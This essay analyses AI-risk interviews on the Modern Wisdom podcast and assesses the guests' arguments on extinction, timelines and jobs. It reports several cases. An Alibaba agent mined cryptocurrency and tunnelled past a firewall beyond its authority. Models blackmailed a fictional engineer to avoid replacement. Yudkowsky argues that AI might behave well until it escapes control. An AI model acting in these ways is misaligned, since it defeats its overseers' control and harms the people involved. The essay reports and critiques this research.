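# The questions Chris Williamson asks his guests about the dangers of AI

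## Who is asking, and in which interviews?

Chris Williamson, a former nightclub promoter from Stockton-on-Tees, has hosted the interview podcast Modern Wisdom since 2018. He usually talks to a single guest, often for well over an hour. In Practical Ecommerce's *‘Modern Wisdom’ Is a Media Sensation* (December 2021), he said the show covers human nature, marketing, philosophy, fitness, health and "pretty much everything". The BBC profile *Chris Williamson* (October 2022) reports that during the 2020 lockdown he decided to treat the show as a job, increased its output to three episodes a week, took coaching in speaking, acting and comedy, and went after better-known guests. Since at least 2021 his guests have included researchers and writers who warn that AI could do enormous harm, and could even cause human extinction.

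Modern Wisdom has a large audience. Spotify ranked it eighth among podcasts worldwide in 2025, apparently by total minutes listened, according to Podnews' *Spotify Wrapped*. TheWrap's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift and The Weeknd Top Spotify's List* grouped it with the wellness podcasts in that top ten, which gives some idea of what most listeners come for. The show had 525,000 YouTube subscribers when the BBC wrote about it in 2022. By 14 November 2026 it had 4.51 million, according to a count by the analytics firm vidIQ cited in *Chris Williamson PR* (2026), a page on the public relations trade site Everything-PR. Many subscribers will never have played a given episode, so these numbers are only a rough guide to who heard about AI, but the early AI interviews had a much smaller audience than the recent ones. At the end of 2021 the show had 30 million downloads across 400 episodes, or about 75,000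 an episode, by Practical Ecommerce's figures.

### The AI interviews

At least seven of the more than 1,100 episodes in the archive are mainly about the dangers or the future of AI, and there may be others.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| #297 | March 2021 | Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem* | Why machines pursue goals their makers did not intend |
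| #364 | 28 August 2021 | Stuart Russell, computer scientist and textbook author | How to give machines goals safely |
| #650 | 6 July 2023 | Geoffrey Miller, evolutionary psychologist | How serious the threat to humanity is |
| #803 | June 2024 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | What life would be like if AI solved our problems |
| #979 | August 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster who interviews AI researchers | How far AI has come and where it is going |
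| #1011 | October 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Why superintelligence would kill everyone |
| #1079 | 2 April 2026 | Tristan Harris, former design ethicist at Google | The race between AI companies and how to stop it |

AI also comes up in episodes about other subjects. StationLM's *Chris Williamson*, a page on a service that transcribes and summarises podcasts, lists twelve Modern Wisdom episodes from February to May 2026, of which only the Harris interview is mainly about AI. Cal Newport, who writes about concentration, discussed AI's effect on attention in #1067 on 5 March. The investor David Friedberg discussed cheap and widely available AI in #1084 on 13 April, along with fusion power and reversing ageing. The other episodes cover subjects more typical of the show, such as birth rates, office ergonomics, dating and productivity. Williamson also covers catastrophe separately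 from AI. In the summer of 2026 he interviewed the journalist Annie Jacobsen about biological weapons, and none of the eighteen chapter titles in Apple's listing mentions AI, although helping people make such weapons is among the AI risks that researchers discuss most.

### How Williamson came to the subject

Williamson told Harris that his interest in AI safety dated from "2017, 2018" and that Harris had done much to start it, according to StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a machine-made transcript of their interview. He said he listened to the audiobook of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017. That led him to the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre Bostrom ran at Oxford until it closed in 2024; the philosopher William MacAskill; Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded; and the blogger Scott Alexander.

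The credit to Harris is a little odd, because Harris says in the same interview that his work on AI began in January 2023, when people inside the AI companies called to warn him about the pace of the race. In 2017 he was known for criticizing social media and the ways it holds people's attention. Williamson also says that Harris inspired one of the show's first episodes, in 2018, with an inventor of the Light Phone, a phone for people who want fewer distractions. So Williamson seems to have come to AI through social media, and then learned about it from a fairly small circle of writers who knew one another's work and took the danger seriously from the start. Bostrom, MacAskill and Yudkowsky all later became his guests.

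That circle's central idea is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want it to pursue. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. While the machine is weak, it runs a factory. If it becomes far more capable than people, the same goal gives it reasons to acquire metal, money, energy and computers, and to resist being switched off, because a machine that is off makes no paperclips. Human bodies and the farmland that feeds them also contain atoms it could turn into paperclips. The machine would be following its makers' instructions, without hatred or malfunction, but those instructions leave out nearly everything the makers care about.

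An outcome like that is the extreme case of an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition matters for the later interviews, because a permanent loss need not involve any deaths. Harris described such a loss, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because it performs better, until people no longer have any real say. Williamson summed up the paperclip worry as a slightly imprecise goal in the hands of a very powerful agent. He then pointed out, and Harris agreed, that Harris's scenario was different because it would be bad even if the machines did as they were told.

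### How the questions changed

The questions Williamson advertises have changed a lot in five years. In its notes for the Russell interview, Modern Wisdom (2021) offered to explain how AI systems had already manipulated listeners' preferences to make them more predictable, why social media companies do not know what their own algorithms are doing, and what better way Russell had found to give machines goals. (In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have reason to ask, watch and let people switch them off.) These questions are mostly about why a machine ends up doing the wrong thing.

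Modern Wisdom's *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?* (2023) came out in July, seven months after ChatGPT's release. According to the episode description, Miller explains the key risks from AI, the three biggest existential risks to civilisation, and whether a large language model could become conscious simply by growing more powerful. A year later, the subject with Bostrom was what happens if AI goes well. His new book, *Deep Utopia*, is about what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology has taken care of every practical problem. The focus had returned to danger by October 2025, when Yudkowsky came on after publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Much of the April 2026 conversation with Harris is about politics: which agreements between countries could slow the AI race, and how anyone would check that the other side was keeping them.

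The change in Williamson's questions is easy to overstate. The notes from 2021 already mention a superintelligent machine with no regard for human wellbeing, and describe the matter as perhaps the most important question of the century. Social media, which took up half of the notes for Russell, also takes up a good part of the Harris interview. Some of the change also came from the guests, who often had new work to promote. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had books, and Harris was in Austin, where Williamson lives, for the premiere of *The AI Doc*, a documentary Harris had helped to bring about.

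### How he interviews

Most of Williamson's turns in the 128-minute Harris interview are a line or two long, such as "What do you mean anti-human?", "Why can't wisdom be programmed" and "How long have we got?" When he speaks at greater length, he often restates the guest's point in plainer words. For example, Harris argues that a government that gets its revenue from AI has less reason to spend money on schools and hospitals. Williamson replies that governments used to look after people because people were the engine of the economy, and Harris agrees. Such restatements help listeners who have lost track of the argument, but they also mean that Williamson repeats the guest's claim without fully examining it.

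Williamson's plain questions can be more useful than they seem. After that same exchange, he asks where the AI companies' revenue will come from if nobody has a wage to spend, and adds, "Is that a stupid question?" Harris starts on a different story. Williamson says they need to finish the first point and asks again, and Harris admits that he does not know and does not think anybody does. This is one of the most useful moments in the interview, and a more expert interviewer might have been too embarrassed to ask the question.

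Williamson's sharpest disagreement with Harris is about Peter Thiel, the technology investor. Harris says that when Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Thiel whether the human species should survive, Thiel stuttered for 17 seconds. Williamson asks whether Harris has seen the whole clip. He says he is no devotee of Thiel's, but that the hesitation made complete sense in context because Thiel was talking about human suffering. The clip then plays, along with a couple of minutes of the conversation before it. Douthat asks Thiel to confirm that he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel wavers, and Douthat remarks on how long he is taking. Thiel then says yes, but that he would also like "to radically solve these problems", and talks about transhumanism, the project of transforming the human body with technology. Williamson immediately says that it does not look great and that he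 may have misremembered. After Harris presses him a little, he concedes the point completely.

Williamson handled this well. He challenged a guest on a point of fact, accepted the evidence, and admitted to a very large audience that he had been wrong. He may have conceded more than he had to, since Thiel does answer yes, and the talk of transhumanism is close to the context Williamson remembered. But the argument is about how Thiel behaved when someone asked him an awkward question, and it has very little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

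Williamson challenges the more important claims less. When he asks about an incident at the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an AI system in training reportedly began to mine cryptocurrency without instructions, Harris speaks for more than a thousand words almost without interruption. He moves from Alibaba to an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive, then to AI that improves itself. Harris does mention that the blackmail took place in a simulation. Williamson asks what happens if safety turns out not to be a problem, but not how the researchers set up the experiment or how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. Earlier, Williamson had himself brought up a study on language models that reason worse after training on viral posts, introducing it with the words "Scientists just proved".

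Williamson pushes when a guest dodges a choice, but he seems to stop after about one follow-up. He asks whether Harris would halt all development of AI models if he could coordinate the whole world, and Harris replies that the people building the technology would prefer that. Williamson asks what Harris himself would do, and Harris says he would defer to those people. Williamson also asks him to choose between totalitarian rule over the rest of the world and the possible destruction of humanity. When Harris says he does not want a totalitarian state, Williamson asks which he would pick. Harris talks about a "narrow path" between the two and never picks, and Williamson lets it go. At another point, Williamson suggests that science fiction has made people too ready to dismiss real warnings. Harris takes him to mean nearly the opposite, that films have made the two of them gullible, and defends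 himself at length. Williamson does not correct him.

### Transcripts and descriptions as evidence

Speech-recognition software produced most transcripts of the show, and many, including the one from StationLM, have no speaker labels. The context usually makes it clear who is talking, as when Harris calls the other speaker Chris, but a short remark could belong to either man. The software also gets names wrong. Yudkowsky becomes "Eliot Jukowski", and the Light Phone's inventor, Kaiwei Tang, is "Kai Wei" in the transcript and "Kai Weiss" in the summary above it. These errors won't mislead anyone, but the software can also drop a "not", so an exact quotation needs checking against the recording. The summary is less reliable than the transcript. For example, its entry for Thiel includes the hesitation but omits Williamson's objection.

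Episode descriptions and chapter titles come from the show and are meant to persuade people to listen. The description of Modern Wisdom's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) begins with why AI is distinct from other technologies, and Williamson does ask Harris that, almost word for word. The description also lists how worried Harris is about deepfakes and misinformation campaigns. In the transcript, Williamson asks about neither, and Harris mentions deepfakes only once, in passing, among smaller problems that would come before the biggest one.

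## How real is the danger, how soon could it come, and why do experts disagree?

Early in #1079, Williamson asks Tristan Harris why AI is different from other technology. Harris replies that programmers wrote older software line by line, so computers followed instructions that somebody had chosen. Nobody writes the abilities of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a vast amount of text, and a training program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the text. The developers then have to test the model to find out what it can do. In StationLM's transcript, Harris compares the finished model to a brain scan, which shows the active regions but not everything the person is capable of.

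Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in #1011 starts from the same fact and ends in human extinction. It offers an answer to why a machine would turn on its makers, a question Williamson had already discussed with Stuart Russell in #364. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argues that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone dies.

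### Yudkowsky's three premises

Yudkowsky's first premise is that developers grow AI systems rather than program them. According to a machine-made summary of Modern Wisdom's *#1011* (2025), he says that the companies therefore don't know how to make a system friendly. He thinks their alignment methods barely work on today's models and will fail on much more capable ones. He points to chatbots that have driven some users into delusions and then argued against the people trying to help. He compares these chatbots to a thermostat, which keeps a room at one temperature without wanting anything, and doesn't claim that they have intentions.

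But people often control things they don't understand in detail. Farmers bred docile cattle long before anyone knew about genes, and AI companies have had some success with changing how their models behave. *Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic stopped its models from blackmailing in a well-known test by changing their training data. The article also partly supports Yudkowsky. A model trained on situations very similar to the test blackmailed less often, but did no better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. So it is hard to know whether a repair has worked. That is a real problem, but a smaller one than repairs failing, as Yudkowsky claims they will.

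Yudkowsky's next premise is that intelligence does not bring benevolence. He once believed that a very smart AI would work out the right thing to do and do it. He gave that up because he could find no rule of computation that ties skill at reaching goals to having good goals. He describes three ways in which an indifferent superintelligence, like Bostrom's paperclip machine, could kill everyone without hating them. It might cover the planet with factories until the heat became unbearable, use human bodies as fuel or raw material, or kill people because they could launch nuclear weapons or build a rival.

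The premise that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent to people. An LLM learns from human writing, and its developers then train it to have a particular character, so it might acquire some concern for people. Shortform's *#1011* (2025), a summary with a list of counterarguments, includes the possibility that early training could make an AI cooperative. A follow-up question is most needed on the step from "not necessarily kind" to "everyone dies", where Yudkowsky has to show that training will produce goals so far from human ones that pursuing them leaves no room for people.

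Yudkowsky's last premise is that people would not get a second try. When early aviators crashed, others learned from the wreckage and tried again. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment too if they had unlimited attempts, but a superintelligence that escaped control would leave nobody to make another attempt. He adds that AI systems' abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to align them.

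One objection is that researchers will get many tries before the one that could kill them. If AI improves gradually, each generation of models will produce failures that people can study and survive. Yudkowsky answers that those models are too weak for people to learn much from them. He expects an AI that still runs in human data centres to avoid doing anything that would get it switched off, and to act differently once it has its own machines and power. In his view, people would first see how it behaves with that independence when they could no longer stop it.

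Much therefore depends on whether AI improves in steps small enough for the lessons of one generation to apply to the next, which nobody knows. The argument is a good reason to think that building superintelligence soon would be reckless, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near certainty about the result.

### The Alibaba agent and the blackmail test

Harris relies more on two incidents than on theory. One involved ROME, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and take actions) built by a team linked to Alibaba. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the cloud company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring, and when the researchers compared the alert times with the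 agent's logs, they found that the traffic occurred when ROME was running code.

ROME had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network to an outside computer, which can let someone outside get past a firewall. None of its tasks included instructions to tunnel or mine, and neither was necessary to complete them. The agent was being trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, and the researchers called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of that process.

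Harris gets most of this right and reads some of it almost word for word, but he adds his own explanation of the motive. He compares ROME to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and says it realised that extra resources would let it go on helping its user. The paper's account of the incident doesn't include any such reasoning by the model, the amount mined, or the number of training runs affected. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* notes that the trigger for the mining is unclear, and that ROME may have learned about mining from its training data. An agent that repeats a pattern from its training data is a security problem, but a different one from an agent that has worked out why it needs money.

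Harris also called it a study from "just last week", but The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* dates the first version of the paper to December 2025. He may have meant the wide coverage that came later, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) on 7 March. The Block also reports that ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at any time. This is a fairly small model, so unauthorised behaviour of this kind doesn't require anything close to superintelligence.

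In the other incident, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

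Harris quotes these figures but leaves out that the researchers deliberately gave the models a choice between failure and harm. They said that real situations usually offer other options. Fortune (2025) also quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 "generally prefers" ethical means of preserving itself when it has them. So the 96% describes what happened after the researchers had removed nearly every alternative, and it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would try blackmail.

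*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader criticism of experiments like this. It compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted a chimp's signs, he found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, want AI researchers to use proper control conditions and fewer words that attribute thoughts to machines. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

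An artificial test can still be useful. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that an LLM simulates a character, and an unusual situation shows what that character would do. Car companies crash cars into walls for a similar reason, although most drivers never hit one. The blackmail test was useful because it showed that several companies' models would do something their makers had tried to prevent.

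It also led to improvements. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, though Harris still spoke of the blackmail in the present tense in 2026. The company traced the behaviour mainly to what the model had absorbed before its safety training, and that training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In one experiment, training on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers added the AI's ethical reasoning to those examples, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a moral dilemma.

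That is good evidence that developers can influence the models they grow, but it doesn't prove the models are safe. Summerfield and colleagues cite research showing that models can often tell a test from a real conversation, so a model may score zero on a famous test partly because it recognizes the test. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

### Would there be any warning?

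In #1079, Williamson asks whether AI is an unusual kind of existential risk. Smallpox causes small outbreaks before large ones, he says, and climate change brings smoke and rising seas, but AI might keep improving efficiency, living standards and economic output until the moment it goes badly wrong. Harris agrees and credits the physicist Max Tegmark with the image of a view that gets better and better just before a cliff. Yudkowsky had used a similar image in #1011, of people dancing through a field of daisies that ends at a cliff.

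It is a good question because it explains why people might not demand action in time. Their own experience with AI gives them little reason to worry. Williamson says later in the interview that people often feel bad after two hours of social media, but an AI that explains a medical report or helps them fix a car leaves them better off.

He is less convincing on the lack of early signs, since he and Harris had just spent a good part of the interview discussing some. The Alibaba incident even has an entry in a public log of AI incidents, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). But these signs turn up in server logs and research papers, where most users won't see them. AI isn't unique in this respect either, because biotechnology could go on producing better medicines until somebody released an engineered virus.

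Yudkowsky's version is more troubling, because he expects a dangerous AI to behave well while it is weak. If he is right, good behaviour is little comfort. His theory is also very hard to test by watching what models do, since bad behaviour would support it but good behaviour wouldn't count against it. Researchers would need some way to look inside the models.

Williamson also thinks films about killer machines have taught people to hear a real warning as fiction. He compares this to the experience of COVID, which he calls a "bad vaccine". He argues that it made people sceptical about pandemics, so they may respond badly to a worse one. As the previous section described, Harris misunderstood him, and the two did not properly discuss the idea.

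The idea that fiction can make a danger harder to take seriously seems plausible, though Williamson offers no evidence for it. Harris may have given an example when he compared a real security incident to HAL 9000. Williamson also recalls that Bostrom's paperclip machine made people who worried about AI sound ridiculous. But Harris says in the same interview that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, helped bring about arms control talks. So fiction can also make a danger easier to take seriously, perhaps when it shows ordinary people suffering the consequences rather than a villain like HAL.

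Neither man mentioned that fiction may also matter because LLMs learn from it. Anthropic found that training a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the company's principles reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the material was unrelated to the test.

### How soon?

Williamson has asked about when the most powerful AI will arrive in at least three interviews. Episode #979, with Dwarkesh Patel, includes chapters titled "Is AGI Imminent?" and "Are LLMs the Blueprint for AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can do.

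Patel thought AGI was further off than many people in San Francisco believed. *AGI Is Not Around The Corner*, a machine-made summary of a clip from the episode, says he had spent hundreds of hours trying to get models to help with podcast tasks such as editing transcripts. His main complaint was that they didn't learn on the job. A human assistant gradually learns an employer's preferences and stops repeating mistakes, but a model forgot everything when the session ended. He thought people were too impressed by progress in coding, where developers had huge amounts of training data. On the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%.

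That answer is useful because it names a missing ability that people can look for. Patel was still making the argument in a December 2025 episode of his own show (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). In August 2026 he released an episode called "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning", according to StationLM's listing. The title suggests he had come to think the obstacle was being overcome.

Yudkowsky declines to give a date. In episode #1011, he points out that even the people who make a breakthrough can misjudge when it will come, citing Enrico Fermi and the Wright brothers. Fermi doubted that a nuclear chain reaction was achievable, then built the first reactor in 1942. According to the episode summary, the Wrights believed flight was centuries away, but Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that it would take fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky says that superintelligence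 might need only larger versions of current systems, or one more advance as important as deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He thinks it could arrive within the two or three years that some companies talk about.

The examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not in which direction. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Yudkowsky's refusal is still consistent with the rest of his argument, since someone can have good reasons to think a bridge will collapse without knowing which lorry will bring it down. But his refusal means listeners can't check his prediction by waiting for a deadline to pass.

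When Williamson asks "How long have we got?" in #1079, Harris says that no one knows and suggests asking instead how people would be behaving if things were going to turn out well. The original question still matters, though his suggestion may be good advice for someone who feels helpless. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate could be very useful if superintelligence is thirty years away, but useless if it is three years away. Harris had been more definite earlier in the interview, when he said that AI companies planned to start recursive self-improvement within 12 months. This means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

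Enough time has passed to test that forecast, as well as Williamson's suggestion to Harris that LLMs "seem to be maybe asymptoting out", or approaching a limit. Williamson also asked whether AGI would need an entirely new design, but Harris said the question was outside his expertise.

The results since then show no sign of a limit. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Progress was faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test with unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The best models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2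 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Williamson was wrong about the slowdown, though he had hedged it with a "maybe". His question about a new design is still open, because rapid improvement doesn't prove that the same approach will lead to AGI. Even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

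Harris's forecast has until spring 2027 to come true, and the evidence so far is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

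The two statements are easier to reconcile if recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. AI now helps build its successors, which seems to be what Kavukcuoglu meant. Harris described something much more extreme, in which a company presses a button and a million digital researchers replace the human ones. Google DeepMind still depends heavily on people, according to its own figures. Harris had supported his forecast with the claim that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, but research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean.

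### Why experts disagree

Many AI researchers know these arguments and are much less worried than Yudkowsky. In #1011, he suggests that this is partly because people who depend financially on the growth of AI have a motive to believe it is safe. He compares them to the makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol, who convinced themselves that they were doing no harm. The section after next covers the motives of company leaders.

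Financial interest is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Yudkowsky seems to accept this, since he treats the danger of superintelligence as a separate question from its builders' motives. People who warn about AI have interests too. Yudkowsky had a book to sell, though he told Williamson he had tried to make sure he could admit to being wrong without losing his income. Harris felt the need to tell listeners that he made no money from *The AI Doc*.

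Some sceptics don't work for AI companies. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the guest in #1067, spent more than an hour of his own podcast replying to Yudkowsky in *The Case Against Superintelligence*. Williamson had this informed critic of Yudkowsky's argument on the show only weeks before Harris, in an episode about attention.

Some of the disagreement is about whether LLMs are enough. Patel's list of episodes from October and November 2025 includes two prominent doubters, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped found OpenAI. Karpathy thought AGI was still a decade away, and Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, explains that Karpathy was thinking of an AI that could work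 like an employee or an intern, a much higher standard than completing a single task. Sutskever runs an AI company, so if money alone explained experts' views, we would expect him to be more enthusiastic about current methods.

Other experts expect AI to keep improving quickly but think society will absorb it slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Even if a model passes an exam, a hospital can't replace its procedures overnight, and it has to work out who is responsible when the model makes a mistake. Kapoor and his colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research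 seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence.

Yudkowsky could accept all of that about hospitals and still expect extinction, because the superintelligence he describes wouldn't need people to adopt it and would build its own factories and power stations. The disagreement is about whether an AI could gain that much power without people's cooperation, and better benchmark scores alone won't settle it.

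## What happens to jobs and meaning, and what should a listener do?

AI could put people out of work even if it stays under human control. When Williamson discussed jobs with Dwarkesh Patel in #979, Patel based his answer on what he saw as a weakness of the models of 2025, that they didn't learn from experience. *AI Safety, The China Problem, LLMs & Job Displacement*, a machine-made summary of the episode, reports his view that workers are valuable largely because of the context they pick up over time. He doubted that existing models could transform the economy if progress stopped there.

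Patel also thought AI would take over programming before manual work. He explained this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Human movement evolved over billions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. AI developers also have far more published code than data about what it feels like to move a hand.

Patel expected much bigger effects if models did learn on the job. A company could make as many copies of a trained AI worker as it liked, which it can't do with a person, and every copy could use what the others had learned. By August 2026 he seemed to think developers were making progress on getting models to learn this way, so this part of his answer now matters more.

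### The intelligence curse

Harris's argument in #1079 is about power as well as jobs. He calls it the intelligence curse and credits Luke Drago, who makes the argument most fully in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays he wrote with Rudolf Laine. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools, since it needs only enough workers to get the oil to a port.

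The argument is that if AI can do most work more cheaply than people, money that used to go to employees will go to the owners of the models, chips and data centres. Governments would then collect most of their taxes from those companies, and a new school would no longer pay for itself, because its pupils wouldn't grow up to earn taxable wages. People would also lose the means to object. Harris points out that unions could bargain because factories needed their members, and people without jobs can't put pressure on anyone by striking.

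Williamson recognised that all of this could happen even if AI safety succeeded. Better alignment wouldn't help, because the machines in this scenario already do what their owners want. The remedy would have to change who owns them or how governments share out the proceeds.

Oil states show that the curse isn't inevitable. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea 109 infants per thousand still died in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend money on welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt. Norway did better than either country, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

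Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless. Harris seems less sure. He says about 20% unemployment was enough to bring fascism to Germany and revolution to France. (The German figure was closer to 30% by 1932, and nobody has reliable figures for France in 1789.) But if mass unemployment brings governments down, governments have a strong reason to look after people who lose their jobs, which weakens the rest of his argument.

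Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom produce no income for the state but do vote. The comparison isn't perfect, because today's workers pay for pensions and expect to receive their own, but it does show that governments respond to more than revenue. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago described the curse as a set of incentives and said it didn't guarantee that governments would stop caring about people.

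### Who would buy the products?

Harris had no answer when Williamson asked who would buy anything once incomes disappeared. Williamson then asked whether the economy would stop, and Harris thought something like that would happen. The essays Harris relied on describe a different and in some ways bleaker outcome, in which the economy keeps running but most people have no part in it. Companies could sell energy, chips and robots to one another, and rich owners could pay for whatever they wanted, such as a colony on Mars.

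Basic economics supports the first half of that answer. The money from every sale becomes somebody's income, so automation moves spending power between groups rather than destroying it. A slump could still happen if the people who gained that money saved most of it and invested little, which is close to what Williamson had in mind. But governments know how to fight a slump by spending money or giving it to people who will spend it.

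A more hopeful reply is that people might keep some jobs even if AI were better at everything. As long as computing power is limited, companies will want to use it where it earns the most and pay people to do the rest. Competition should also make many products cheaper. But the remaining jobs might not pay enough to cover food and rent.

The remaining option is redistribution, but Harris asks when a small group has ever taken all the wealth and then deliberately shared it with everyone else. He later suggests an "intelligence dividend" modelled on Norway's oil fund, so he evidently thinks a government could do it. His objection is stronger across borders. American voters might win a share of an American company's profits, but they have little reason to send part of it to a call centre worker in Manila.

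The evidence from 2026 shows much less disruption than Harris describes, though young people may already be finding it harder to get work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. AI may not be the only cause, because those effects began in 2022, when rising interest rates also led many technology companies to cut back on hiring. Harris used the Philippines as an example and guessed that customer service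 made up 90% of its economy. The industry employs well over a million people there, but it makes up less than a tenth of the economy. Losing those jobs would hurt the country badly, but it would keep most of its income.

### What would people do all day?

In his interview, #803, Bostrom moves past the problem that worries Harris. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have built superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth, and asks what would then give their lives meaning. The chapter list for Modern Wisdom's *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?* shows about twelve minutes on the human experience in a "solved world" and less than seven on the current state of AI safety.

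Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumentality" for a condition in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. This would affect more than paid work. People without jobs could still go running, study or bring up children, but people do these things partly for the results. If a pill made people fit and a machine taught children better than their parents could, much of the reason for the effort would disappear. Technology might even let people alter their minds so that they never felt bored.

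He answers that a good life doesn't have to be a useful one. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they choose to get a ball into a hole using only clubs, even though they could carry it there.

Invented purposes may not be enough, because people often want to be needed. Feeding a baby matters because the baby would otherwise go hungry, but nobody is worse off if a golfer walks off the course. Bostrom replies that some purposes depend on a particular person. If someone's friend wants to hear them sing, a better singer is no substitute. That answer works well for friendship and family, but less well for a doctor whose sense of purpose came from treating sick strangers.

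This question suits Modern Wisdom because much of the show is about improving yourself through effort. The description of the Bostrom episode recommends an interview with David Goggins, an endurance athlete, about mastering your life. One of Bostrom's chapters is called "The Value of Daily Struggles". If a pill could supply discipline, people would no longer need to struggle for it and would do so only as a hobby.

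### What the guests ask listeners to do

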